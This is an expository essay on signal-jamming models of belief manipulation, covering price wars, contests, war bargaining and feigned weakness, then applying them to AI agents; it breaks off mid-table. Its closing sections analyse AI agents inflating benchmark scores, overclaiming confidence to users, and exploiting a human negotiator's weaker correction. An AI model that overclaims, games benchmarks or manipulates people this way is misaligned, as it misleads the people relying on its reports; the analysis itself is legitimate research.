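It is less certain that the spoiled tests caused the delay. Economists who had testified for the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, later wrote that the spoiled tests were part of the reason, because Procter & Gamble decided it needed more tests. But a company that meets such prices in every city it tries may also hesitate because it expects to meet them in the next one. The Commission never settled the question. It dismissed the case in 1984, two years before Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, because it considered the relevant market to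 be the whole country, where General Foods had a share of only 24 per cent.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In the experiment in *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* (Kloosterman, 2022), established firms faced entrants who did not know how strong demand was and saw only their own profits. Established firms jammed more often when future rounds carried more weight, as the theory predicts. But entrants also stayed out by mistake when the established firm had not jammed. *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (Wilson, 1987) reports that an earlier experiment by Isaac and Smith found no predatory pricing, though theory suggested that the conditions were right for it.

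### When both sides manipulate

Two established competitors can jam each other's signals. *Duopoly Signal Jamming* (Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano, 1992) models two firms that are unsure how strong demand is and learn about it from market prices, which also move at random. Neither firm can see how much the other produces. If the firms are alike, both produce more than they otherwise would, which pushes prices down and makes demand look weak to the rival. If they already know almost everything about demand for the second firm's product, the first firm may produce less, probably because a higher price for its own product makes the second firm think the first is in a strong position and cut its output.

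The more recent *Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain* (Taub, 2023) models two firms, each with private information about demand for its own product. Each firm tries to infer the other's information from a noisy price while producing extra output to obscure its own.

Wilson wrote his review for a workshop on preventing nuclear war, and warned against applying such results to politics. He doubted that what holds between firms also holds between states, though an example from a market can disprove a supposedly general rule. One difference is that a price war benefits customers, while a struggle between states has no obvious third party who gains.

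A contest with no customers shows what two-sided manipulation does by itself. Suppose two sides, A and B, have to divide a prize of 800. Each measures the other's strength, but the other can secretly inflate the measurement. They divide the prize according to the resulting estimates, with half going to each side if the estimates are equal. For every point by which one side's estimated strength exceeds the other's, it gets another 1% of the prize, so the stake, v, is 0.01 × 800 = 8. Everything else is as in the coaching example, with k and λ both at 0.5 and a prior estimate of 100 for each side.

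Each side therefore faces the applicant's problem. It inflates its rival's measurement of it by 8 × 0.5/0.5 = 8 points, at a cost of 16. Each side subtracts 8 from its measurement of the other, so both estimates average 100 and each side expects 400 minus the 16 it has spent, or 384. If A stops inflating while B continues, B still subtracts 8 points, so its estimate of A is 4 points too low. A's expected share falls to 46 per cent of the prize, or 368.

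| | B inflates by 8 | B doesn't inflate |
|---|---|---|
| A inflates by 8 | A gets 384, B gets 384 | A gets 416, B gets 368 |
| A doesn't inflate | A gets 368, B gets 416 | A gets 400, B gets 400 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by inflating, whatever the other does, yet both would be 16 better off if neither did. The four outcomes don't depend on how much the sides subtract, as long as both subtract the same amount, because only the difference between the two estimates matters. Two credulous sides that subtracted nothing would overrate each other by 4 points, but they would still divide the prize equally and waste as much as two sides that understood each other perfectly.

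A real difference in strength doesn't change the incentive to inflate, just as ability didn't change the applicant's incentive. If A is stronger, it gets a larger share on average, but both sides still inflate by 8. B can't close the gap by inflating, but it would fall further behind if it stopped.

Being good at manipulation doesn't help either if the rival knows about it. Suppose A can inflate its measurement at half the usual cost, so its k is 0.25. It then inflates by 16 points and spends 32. B subtracts 16, so A's share stays at half, and A ends up with 368 while B gets 384. A would gain from its talent only if B underestimated that talent.

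The waste also grows faster than the prize. With a prize of 1,600, one point is worth 16, so each side inflates by 16 points and spends 64. Together they use up 8 per cent of the prize, compared with 4 per cent when it was 800. More accurate intelligence also raises spending, as a more precise test did for the applicant. With the original prize of 800, each side would spend 41 if the standard deviation of the noise fell from 10 to 5.

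This assumes that each side acts on its honest estimate of the other. In real bargaining, A would want to understate B's strength whatever it privately believes, and either side might reject the proposed division and fight.

### Rivals who change the facts

Effort in the contest changes only what the other side believes, but in many rivalries it also changes what both sides are trying to measure. In *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, Babichenko (2026) analyses two such rivals, who pull a shared quantity in opposite directions.

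Two people share a room. One wants it a degree warmer than it is now and the other wants it a degree cooler. Each has a machine that can heat or cool, and an unreliable thermometer that only they can read. Draughts also move the temperature at random. In the model, the temperature, X, starts at 0, and the players' targets are +1 and −1. At each moment, a player's loss is the square of the distance between X and their target, plus r times the square of how hard they run their machine. In the main example, r is 0.1 and the game lasts for one unit of time.

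When the first player heats the room, two things happen. The room gets closer to the temperature they want, and the other player's thermometer rises. The other player then cools the room harder, which undoes part of the work. Babichenko calls the value of this second effect the information wedge. It is the price a player should put on shifting the other's beliefs, given how the other will respond. For the first player, Babichenko's conditions for the best strategy come down to

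push at time t = (1/r) × the expected total, from t until the end, of (1 − X − V),

where V is the wedge. Without V, the player would push in proportion to the total shortfall they expect over the rest of the game. With V they hold back, since part of each push will provoke resistance. The wedge disappears if nothing a player does can affect what the other observes.

Two extreme cases show how much the wedge can matter. In both, the average temperature stays at 0 because the two pushes cancel out. If both thermometers are useless, neither player can react to the other, so V is zero and each player starts pushing at a rate of 1/0.1 = 10. If both can see the temperature perfectly, each knows that the other will immediately start to undo any push, and solving the standard equations for such a game gives a starting rate of about 4.6. Leaving aside the players' responses to draughts, pushing against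 one another then costs each of them about 1.1, compared with 3.3 when neither can see.

A person alone in the room, by contrast, would apply the same rule to their best estimate of the temperature whether their thermometer was good or bad. Engineers rely on this to design the estimation and the control separately. Babichenko shows that this separation generally fails when rivals learn from the effects of each other's actions, because each rival's best rule then depends on how well the other can observe.

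Babichenko next compares players who keep their readings private with players who both see the combined readings. Pooling lowers both players' costs, and the gain is about ten times larger when their targets are opposed than when both want the temperature to stay at 0. Giving them a common target removes only the steady pushing in opposite directions and leaves their responses to new readings unchanged. The smaller gain is therefore the value of better estimates alone, and the rest of the larger gain comes from a change in how the rivals treat each other.

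Babichenko describes this extra gain as the welfare cost of belief manipulation. The two extreme cases suggest that rivals push too hard when each expects the other to be slow to notice, and that pooling their readings helps both notice sooner.

In a third calculation, a planner divides a fixed amount of precision between the two players' signals, and one player can push at a quarter of the other's cost (r is 0.05 for one and 0.2 for the other). The total cost is lowest when the lower-cost player gets all the precision. The planner would make the same choice if the players wanted the same thing, since that player can act on the information at lower cost. Even between rivals, both players' costs fall as precision moves toward the lower-cost player, so an even split leaves both with higher costs.

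The less efficient player gains even though the average temperature moves away from their target. An efficient player who sees well can easily undo the other's pushes, so the other has little reason to push. Both save effort, and for the less efficient player this outweighs the worse temperature. The worst arrangement gives all the precision to the less efficient player. That player can see every push but needs a lot of effort to counter it, so the efficient player pushes hard. Babichenko calls the best arrangement "information starvation" and compares it to Thomas Schelling's idea that a party to a conflict can gain by limiting its own options.

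These are numerical results for one model with a few sets of figures, and the factor of ten could change with other costs or a longer game. The players also change a real quantity and not only its appearance, so the results may not carry over to cases where only the appearance is manipulated. Better information reduces the waste in the shared room, but in the contest over the prize it raised each side's spending from 16 to 41, because rivals respond differently to the evidence. In the contest, a side that sees a higher measurement concedes a larger share, so inflating the measurement gains more when the rival trusts it more. In the room, a player who sees the temperature rise acts to lower it, and the sooner they see it, the less the other player gains by raising it.

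## What changes when the hidden quality is resolve?

In the contest over a prize of 800, each side's share changed smoothly with its rival's estimate of its strength, and neither side could reject the division and fight. Real disputes sometimes do end in fighting, depending partly on strength (the ability to win) and partly on resolve (the willingness to endure the losses of a conflict rather than give way).

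Resolve fits the coaching example less well than strength does. The applicant might know no more about her own ability than the employer does, but a government usually has a fair idea of what it would suffer to keep a piece of territory, while its rival has to guess. The employer could adjust an estimate of ability half a point at a time, whereas a government that receives an ultimatum must yield or fight, so a small misjudgement of its resolve can start a war. Coaching also changed only the score, but a government that calls up its reserves to look determined becomes better able to fight, which changes the odds of a war as well as the rival's beliefs.

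### Why rational governments fight

War is costly for both sides, so they should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two sides who dispute $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and which each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

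Suppose side A doesn't know how much side B minds a war. A resolute B counts the cost of war as $10, and an irresolute B counts it as $30. A makes a demand, and B yields or fights. A resolute B will give up as much as $60 to avoid a war, and an irresolute B as much as $80, so A can demand $60 without risking war. If A demands $80, an irresolute B will yield, but a resolute B will fight, and the war is worth $30 to A. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is irresolute, demanding $80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = $65 on average. This is more than $60, so A demands $80, and there is a 30 per cent chance of war.

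Both sides agree on who would win, and A's 70 per cent may be accurate. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon points out that uncertainty about the other side's costs is enough for a war to begin.

A can't learn B's resolve by asking, because an irresolute B would save $20 by passing for a resolute one. Both types would give the same answer, and A would ignore it. This is why Fearon's explanation for war requires one side to have both private information and a reason to misrepresent it. He gives equal weight to another explanation, that sides may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Statements that require no sacrifice can sometimes be informative, however. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that such a threat can convey information if it might damage the wider relationship between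 two states, because a less resolute government then has a reason not to make it.

Fearon finds the problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was genuine, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had secretly backed Austria's plans and didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do in a war. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

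A resolute government can try to prove its resolve by doing something whose drawbacks would deter an irresolute one, such as moving troops or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Actions that risk war work well because a resolute government fears that risk less. Such actions can therefore make war more likely even as they correct the rival's beliefs.

### Mobilisation as warning and preparation

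Calling up troops costs money whether or not there is a war, and it raises the chance of winning one. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models both effects. A defender holds a territory that everyone knows it values at 60. A challenger values the territory at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the challenger knows the figure. The defender mobilises first. The challenger sees this and either drops the matter or mobilises too. If the challenger mobilises, the defender gives up the territory or stands firm, and if it stands firm, the challenger attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning a war is roughly its share of all the forces mobilised.

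In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, war lowers the defender's payoff by 20 and the challenger's by 1, not counting what they spend on mobilising. The defender does best by mobilising 25.

| Value of the territory to the challenger | Challenger's forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | None | Defender keeps the territory |
| 36 to 55 | Enough for its best chance in a war, always below 50 | War |
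| Above 55 | About 50 | Defender gives up the territory |

The chance of war rises from 19 per cent at the outset to 30 per cent once the challenger mobilises. The most determined challengers don't have to fight, because they mobilise enough to make resistance pointless. The risk of war comes from challengers who care enough to fight but not enough to mobilise a force of 50.

By Slantchev's formulas, a challenger that values the territory at 50 mobilises about 10 and has a 29 per cent chance of winning. The defender can work out the figure of 50 from the size of this force. But fighting is now worth about 23 to the defender and, because the challenger has already paid for its forces, about 13 to the challenger. Backing down is worth nothing to either, so they go to war with full knowledge of each other. Uncertainty led the defender to mobilise enough to prefer fighting to backing down, but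 not enough to deter the challenger. Had it known the challenger's resolve from the start, it would have mobilised 37, which would have deterred the challenger.

The two sides in this model can't divide the territory, so the model doesn't fully answer Fearon's question of why they don't strike a bargain at the last moment. Slantchev replies that some crises are about a line the other side must not cross, such as the one in January 1991, when the United States refused to negotiate over anything short of Iraq's complete withdrawal from Kuwait. The explanation therefore suits crises like that one better than crises in which the two sides could compromise.

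Bluffing is possible in this model only where there is no danger of war. If a war costs the challenger 35 instead of 1, the defender mobilises just 7 and gives up the territory whenever the challenger mobilises. About 13 per cent of the challengers that mobilise would have backed down if the defender had stood firm. The defender knows this, but doesn't think standing firm is worth the risk.

Wolton (2018), in *Decentralized Information transmission in the shadow of conflict*, is more doubtful that such displays work as messages. If the other country can adjust its response perfectly to whatever it learns, spending money just to show resolve conveys nothing. A military build-up does convey information, but only as a side effect of the country arming to become stronger.

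### Why a strong side might hide its strength

Fearon also noted that governments sometimes conceal what they can do. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon thought the wish to protect such advantages might explain some disagreements about relative strength, but said nobody had worked out a theory of this. Slantchev (2010) later did so in *Feigning Weakness*.

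His main case is the Korean War. By late September 1950, UN forces under American command had routed the North Korean army, and American leaders had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. They tried to find out whether China would intervene. China had not moved large forces into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had issued warnings, but partly through a diplomatic channel the Americans distrusted. American leaders judged the risk negligible.

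By late November China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads. Any who had to march by day were under orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. The American command still believed that its more than 440,000 UN troops faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". On 24 November General MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a mass Chinese attack shattered it.

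The Americans had reasoned well by the usual logic of signalling. A government determined to stop them could have shown its army, so one that showed nothing was probably not determined. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong side has incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it strong while they bargain, to get better terms, but weak if they fight, so that the rival comes unprepared.

In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of a prize. Its rival either accepts the demand or goes to war, and if it chooses war, it first decides whether to pay for extra preparations. Suppose the prize is 100, a war costs each side 5, and extra preparations cost 15. A weak side wins 10 per cent of the time against an unprepared rival and never against a prepared one. A strong side wins 90 per cent of the time against an unprepared rival and 70 per cent against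 a prepared one. Preparing gains the rival 10 against a weak side and 20 against a strong one, so it is worth 15 only if the rival thinks the other side is more likely than not to be strong. Before it hears the demand, the rival puts that chance at 60 per cent. These figures are made up, but they satisfy Slantchev's conditions, and his formulas then allow the following equilibrium.

| | Demand for 55 | Demand for 90 |
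|---|---|---|
| How often a weak side makes it | Always | Never |
| How often a strong side makes it | Two times in three | One time in three |
| How often the rival refuses | 50% | 80% |
| Is the rival prepared if it refuses? | No | Yes |
| Average result for a strong side | 70 | 70 |

A strong side that demands 90 reveals its strength. It gets the 90 one time in five and otherwise fights a prepared rival, which is worth 70 − 5 = 65. If it demands 55, it gets the 55 half of the time and otherwise fights an unprepared rival, which is worth 85. Both demands are worth 70 on average, so it is willing to make either. Since 55 is less than the 65 it expects from fighting even a prepared rival, it makes the lower demand only because the rival might refuse. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into a war.

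The rival reasons correctly throughout. When it hears a demand for 55, it puts the chance that its opponent is strong at one half, because weak sides and strong sides pretending to be weak are equally common. But half of the wars it then enters are against a strong opponent it has not prepared for. Weak sides gain from the pretence, because their modest demands no longer reveal their weakness. If only weak sides made modest demands, the most they could safely ask for would be 15.

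Oddly, feints become rarer when surprise is worth more. Suppose preparations cut a strong side's chance of winning to 65 per cent instead of to 70. The rival now loses more if it is unprepared for a strong opponent, so it prepares even when it thinks its opponent is probably weak. Fewer feints are enough to make it that suspicious, so a strong side can pretend to be weak only one time in three.

Slantchev calls a country weak if it has a good army but is unwilling to use it, so "strong" in this model includes resolve. On his reading, Chinese leaders could have shown their forces and demanded that all UN troops stay south of the parallel. If the Americans had gone ahead anyway, they would have come better prepared, and their aircraft could have attacked the Chinese columns. At one point China asked only that American troops not cross and said that South Korean troops could, a modest demand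 of the kind a weak side would make.

Some historians think that China's threats were credible and that the Americans were wrong to dismiss them, while others think that China wanted to fight. Slantchev accepts that war may have been unavoidable by November, and he leaves out domestic politics in both countries. The model shows that hiding an army can be rational for a government that would rather have deterred its enemy, but it can't establish that Mao reasoned this way. Whatever Mao's motives were, the model's practical lesson is that an opponent's failure to display force is weak evidence of weakness if a strong opponent would gain from surprise.

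### When the observer doesn't know the direction of the distortion

The employer could correct test scores because she knew coaching raises them. An observer of resolve may face a side that is exaggerating its resolve or one that is hiding it. Suppose a side lowers its measured resolve by 8 points, and its rival, used to exaggeration, subtracts another 8. The corrected measurement is then 16 points too low, and with λ at 0.5 the estimate is 8 points too low. Without the correction, the estimate would have been only 4 points too low.

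Knowing that both kinds of manipulation exist doesn't help the rival much. Suppose that half of all sides gain 8 from each extra point in the rival's estimate and the other half lose 8, with costs and variances as in the coaching example. If the rival uses the same kind of updating rule as the employer, exaggerators add about 6.6 points to the measurement and hiders subtract the same amount. The average distortion is zero, so the rival can't correct for it by subtraction and can only give the measurement less weight, about 0.41 instead of 0.5. It still overrates each exaggerator by about 2.7 points and underrates each hider by the same amount. Unknown stakes also made coaching hard to correct for, but this case is more extreme because the rival doesn't know whether the stake is positive or negative.

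A side that hides its strength also makes its opponent harder to read. Normally, if an opponent takes big risks, that is some evidence that it is strong. But if a side has worked to make its opponent overconfident, the risks may only show that the deception worked. Slantchev thinks this makes such crises especially hard to settle, because the deceived side keeps its false optimism and the deceiver sees no reason to lower its own expectations.

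### Peace talks and secret arming

In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) study talks in which both sides reveal hidden information that might otherwise cause a war. They find that such talks help once a dispute has begun, but that the prospect of talks can make war more likely overall.

In their model, two sides first decide whether to arm. Neither sees the other's choice, but each correctly anticipates how often the other arms. They then make demands, and they go to war if the demands add up to more than the prize. Suppose the prize is 100, war destroys 20 of it, and arming costs 9. An armed side beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time, and equally matched sides each win half the time.

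Without talks, each side arms half of the time in the best equilibrium, and war breaks out only when both have armed, which is 25 per cent of the time. An armed side gets 64 from an unarmed opponent, the same as it would expect from fighting that opponent, and 40 from a war with an armed one, or 52 on average. An unarmed side gets 50 from another unarmed side and 36 from an armed one, or 43 on average. The difference of 9 equals what arming costs, so neither choice is better.

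Suppose the two sides now meet before making their demands and say whether they have armed. In the equilibria that reduce the risk of war, they tell the truth, and two armed sides sometimes agree on an equal split. If they did so one time in ten and still armed half of the time, the chance of war would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent. But the lower risk of war for an armed side makes arming more attractive. Both sides therefore arm more often, until an armed side again faces a 50 per cent risk of war. This happens when each arms about 55.6 per cent of the time, since 0.556 × 0.9 = 0.5. The total chance of war is then 0.556 × 0.5, or 27.8 per cent.

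Meirowitz and colleagues prove this result for arming costs that are neither too high nor too low, a narrow range in the example, from about 8.2 to 9.9. The result also requires that talks sometimes fail even though a peaceful agreement is available. The result is therefore a reason to look at what governments do before a dispute as well as during it, not a general case against peace talks. In this model, a mediator who hears each side in private and passes on only part of what they say avoids the problem, because weak sides then gain less by arming.

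Arming here resembles signal jamming in that each side hides its effort and the other expects the right amount on average. But arming makes a side stronger, whereas coaching left the applicant no better at the job. Meirowitz and colleagues note that "strength" in their model can also mean resolve. "Arming" then means something like appointing belligerent officials or paying for propaganda that makes the public keener to fight.

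*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2019), by the same four researchers, studies a dispute in which only the challenger can arm in secret. It finds that when outsiders make war less destructive, regardless of whether the challenger has armed, they encourage arming and raise the risk of war.

### Three routes from manipulation to war

Manipulation can lead to war because it creates a false belief, because a rival mistakes restraint for weakness, or because the displays are dangerous in themselves. Knowing that a war broke out isn't enough to tell which of these caused it, and the same is true of the simulated nuclear crises that researchers have run between AI models.

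If beliefs are correct on average, governments don't generally underrate their opponents' resolve, but they can still be wrong about a particular opponent. Side A in the dispute over $100 was right that 70 per cent of opponents would yield, but it still had a war with the other 30 per cent. The errors also don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. A government that underrates its opponent may end up at war, and that damage isn't undone when another government overrates its opponent and gives away more than it needed to.

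It is less clear whether two rational sides can go to war because both are too optimistic about winning. If its opponent also seems confident, each side should wonder what the opponent knows. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that this reasoning rules out mutual optimism as a cause of war between rational opponents, but Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend the older view that it can cause such wars.

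Restraint becomes dangerous when a rival keeps subtracting exaggeration that isn't there. If everybody inflates the measurement of their resolve by 8 points and one side stops, its rival will underrate it by 4 points and may demand more than that side is willing to give. This never happens when beliefs are exactly correct and everyone behaves alike, because nobody is restrained. But suppose one side in ten is honest and rivals can't tell which. Rivals subtract the average inflation of 7.2 points, so they underrate honest sides by about 3.5 points and overrate the others by about 0.4. Their beliefs are right on average, but honest sides are more likely to face a demand they will fight over.

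The Russian warning of July 1914 was cheap talk, since a Russian government that was bluffing could have said the same thing. German leaders expected bluster and so dismissed a genuine threat. This resembles signal jamming, but they had no fixed amount of exaggeration to subtract from the warning.

Displays that are dangerous in themselves can lead to war even when neither side holds a false belief. In Slantchev's model of mobilisation, the defender and the challenger know each other's resolve exactly by the time they go to war. They fight because their own preparations have made war the better choice for both. Better intelligence would prevent that war only if the defender received it before deciding how many troops to call up.

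## What do the models predict for AI agents?

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. When two of them bargain or compete for the same contract, each may have to judge the other's strength from evidence the other can influence. For example, two agents might divide a prize of 800 for their owners, as A and B did earlier. Strength might be the computing power, data and skill an agent could bring to a price war if the talks failed. The measurement might be a benchmark score or a record of past deals. An agent could inflate the measurement by practising on the benchmark's questions or winning a few high-profile contracts at a loss.

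Nobody seems to have applied signal jamming to agents in this position. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warn that agents who are unsure of each other's capabilities and objectives may enter harmful conflicts that both could have avoided. The cause is the one Fearon gave for wars. It lies in incentives, not a lack of skill, so Hammond and colleagues don't expect better AI to remove it by default. They also count "effort devoted to deception and dispelling deception" among the normal losses from private information.

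Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier research agenda, also starts from Fearon and uses a result by Fey and Ramsay on when hidden strength rules out a settlement that everyone would accept. For example, suppose the prize is 100, half of all agents are strong, a strong agent beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equally strong agents each win half the time. A strong agent that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 65 per cent of the time, so it refuses anything less than 65 minus the cost of fighting. A settlement that everyone would accept must give two strong agents at least this much each, which is possible only if fighting costs each of them at least 15.

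Clifton doubts that AI systems would share the starting beliefs this result requires, especially about each other's costs. The coaching example also depends on shared beliefs. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation as tools for studying AI, but not signal jamming.

The predictions below are therefore deductions from the models, made by changing one feature at a time. They are not observations of AI agents.

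### Cheaper manipulation

AI agents can probably do much of the work of manipulation faster than people can. The model represents this as a lower cost parameter, k, and predicts that agents will waste more without deceiving each other more. In the contest over 800, halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 makes each agent inflate its measurement by 16 points instead of 8. The first 8 points cost 8 instead of 16, but the next 8 cost another 24, so each agent wastes 32 instead of 16. Its rival subtracts 16 points instead of 8, so on average the rival believes the same as before.

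The waste can fall instead if there is a limit to how far an agent can push the measurement. Suppose the agent can add at most 10 points. As k falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the waste rises from 16 to 20 and the agent reaches the limit. Below 0.4, the agent still adds 10 points but the waste falls, to 12.5 when k is 0.25 and 2.5 when k is 0.05. Halving k from 0.5 reduces the waste only if the limit is below about 11 points.

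AI developers may already be in a similar race. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English-French language models, includes a game-theoretic model in which developers raise their benchmark scores by mixing test questions into the training data. A developer gains only by doing this more than the others, and its language model loses some general ability as a result. In one version of the game nobody does this. In another, everyone does it to the same degree, so nobody gets ahead and all their language models lose some general ability.

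The signal-jamming model doesn't cover free messages, because when k is zero, each additional point raises the estimate at no cost and the agent would never stop adding points. An agent that merely says it is strong or sure of success is engaging in cheap talk.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models AI agents' claims about their chances of success. For each task, a user either does the work herself or pays an agent a fee to try. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report truthfully and others maximize the fees they collect, and the user doesn't know which kind she has. Honest reporting by a fee-maximizing agent is never an equilibrium. If the user expected it to be honest, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so the agent could overclaim without harming its reputation.

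Suppose an agent is likely to succeed at six of ten tasks but reports high confidence in all ten. A user who understands exactly what it is doing still can't tell which six to hand over. Unlike coaching, which left the differences between applicants intact, these reports hide the differences between tasks. When Arghal and colleagues put a real language model in the agent's role, its reports eliminated 68 per cent of the gains from delegation, and 71 per cent of that loss came from information that no user could have recovered.

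### What AI did to job applications

There is some market evidence on easier manipulation, although the manipulators are people using AI. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model scored the applications from 0 to 18, mostly on how well the worker had tailored them to the job. The average score was 5.16 before ChatGPT and 7.50 after March 2024. Among the later applications, those written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.88.

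Signal jamming predicts this kind of inflation when k falls, but it doesn't predict that employers would give high scores less weight, as they did. If every score had risen by the same amount, employers could have subtracted the increase and kept favouring high scores as much as before. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $25.67 less. Later it was worth only $14.85. Employers were right to give scores less weight, because a high score no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

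Galdin and Silbert interpret this as the collapse of a costly signal like Spence's. As in jamming, employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent on an application. But here the effort was informative, because workers who put more effort into applying tended to do the job better, and employers could recognize them by their well-tailored applications. When workers used the platform's AI tool, the applications that had taken longer scored lower.

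Uneven use of AI may explain part of the change. The standard deviation of scores rose from 2.96 to 4.63. If some of that increase came from differences in who used AI and how well, it would act as noise, like unknown stakes in the coaching example, and that alone would make employers trust the scores less. But it wouldn't explain why the link between effort and score reversed, so the loss of a costly signal probably explains more of the change.

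Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating the pre-ChatGPT market with applications that revealed nothing and took no effort to write. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Signal-jamming models predict that when manipulation gets easier, people waste more effort on it and information stays equally good, whereas in this simulation workers wasted less effort and employers were worse informed.

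*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which similarly found that the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers relied more on work histories.

One model shows that a signal can survive cheaper imitation. Workers know their own ability and can buy AI output to submit as their own. If they can't also sell output on the side, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability. But purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that the most able must meet to stand out, so the most able may work harder than they did before AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which weak workers use AI to match the quality of what strong workers produce by hand. Both groups spend money or effort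 on the work, but the observer can't tell them apart.

Whether easier manipulation wastes effort or destroys information therefore depends on why the measurement was informative. A benchmark score reflects some real strength even if nobody manipulates it, and an observer who knows the usual inflation can still use it. A long, careful proposal may have been informative only because it took a lot of effort to write. If AI agents judge each other's resolve by displays that are hard to produce, making those displays easier is more likely to destroy information, as happened on Freelancer.com.

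### New versions

In Holmström's model, workers' effort to look talented fades if their talent is fixed, because employers eventually learn it, but continues if their talent keeps changing. AI agents change often, as developers release new versions and owners add new tools, so the effort to make them look capable may never fade.

Suppose two agents divide a prize in each round, and each cares only about the next division. When a version of one agent is new, the rival's uncertainty about its strength has a variance of 100, and so does the noise in each measurement. The agent's strength then stays fixed until the next release. The rival gives the first measurement a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4, so the agent inflates them by 8, 5.3 and 4 points. It loses 16, 7.1 and 4 by doing so. If a completely new version arrives after the third round, the rival is as uncertain as at the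 start, and the agent inflates the next measurement by 8 points again.

| New version every | Average waste per agent per round |
|---|---|
| round | 16 |
| 3 rounds | 9 |
| 10 rounds | 3.6 |

If no new version ever came, the waste would shrink towards zero. A new version much like the old one would restart the race less strongly, since the rival could still learn something from the old record.

The rival also has to know that the version has changed. If the developer replaces the version after three rounds without telling the rival, the rival gives the next measurement a weight of 0.2, so the agent inflates it by 3.2 points. But if the rival had judged the old version correctly and the new one is 10 points weaker, the rival still overrates the new one by 8 points after the first measurement. This error comes from trusting an out-of-date record rather than from manipulation, because the rival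 subtracts the right amount for inflation.

Clifton expects that advanced AI systems may be able to modify themselves or create successors. An agent with a poor record might do this so that rivals would disregard its past. Rivals who expected this would be wary of any agent that had just changed.

### Copies and hidden instructions

AI agents may often deal with others built on the same model, as Hammond and colleagues point out. An agent should be able to predict how much its copy will manipulate by asking what it would do itself. It would then subtract the right amount from the first round onward. In the signal-jamming model, this prevents deception but does not reduce the resources wasted on manipulation.

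Some decision theorists think copies could do better, because an agent might refrain from inflating if it reasons that its copy will probably make the same choice. Given the payoffs in the contest over 800, this reasoning implies that an agent should refrain if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its copy will choose as it does. Other decision theorists object that one agent's refraining doesn't cause its copy to refrain.

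Copies may also work for different owners, whose instructions the other side can't read. One owner may want the deal at almost any price and another may just want it settled quickly. Each copy then knows how the other reasons but not what its stakes are, as in the coaching example with unknown stakes. If stakes again have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, cheaper manipulation has these effects:

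| Cost parameter (k) | Waste per agent, stakes known | Average waste per agent, stakes hidden | Typical error, stakes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 17 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 27 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 35 | 8.9 |

If the stakes were known, the typical error would be 7.1 in every row. When manipulation is very easy, hidden instructions limit the waste because rivals trust the measurement less, but the agents also know less about each other. The prediction that easy manipulation leads only to waste therefore holds for agents whose owners want roughly the same thing, or for agents that can see each other's instructions.

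Different AI agents may predict each other less well than copies of the same agent do. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, warns that an AI agent's behaviour shifts with its prompts, retraining and setting, so a description that fits it in one setting may not fit in another. His main concern is that AI agents, which have learned from a vast amount of human writing, may anticipate people well while people can't anticipate them.

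Suppose an AI agent and a human negotiator in the contest each inflate by 8 points. The agent subtracts all 8, but the human subtracts only 4 and so overrates the agent by 2 points, which gives the agent another 2 per cent of the prize. After both pay for their manipulation, the agent ends up with 400 and the human with 368.

### Rivals that learn slowly

In equilibrium, rivals correctly predict how much an agent manipulates, but after a sudden change they may have to learn the new amount from experience. Suppose a rival finds out after each round how much the agent inflated, and moves its estimate halfway to that amount. The rival at first expects no manipulation. The agent then starts to inflate by 8 points, and after four rounds a new technique halves k.

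| Round | Agent inflates by | Rival subtracts | Rival overrates agent by |
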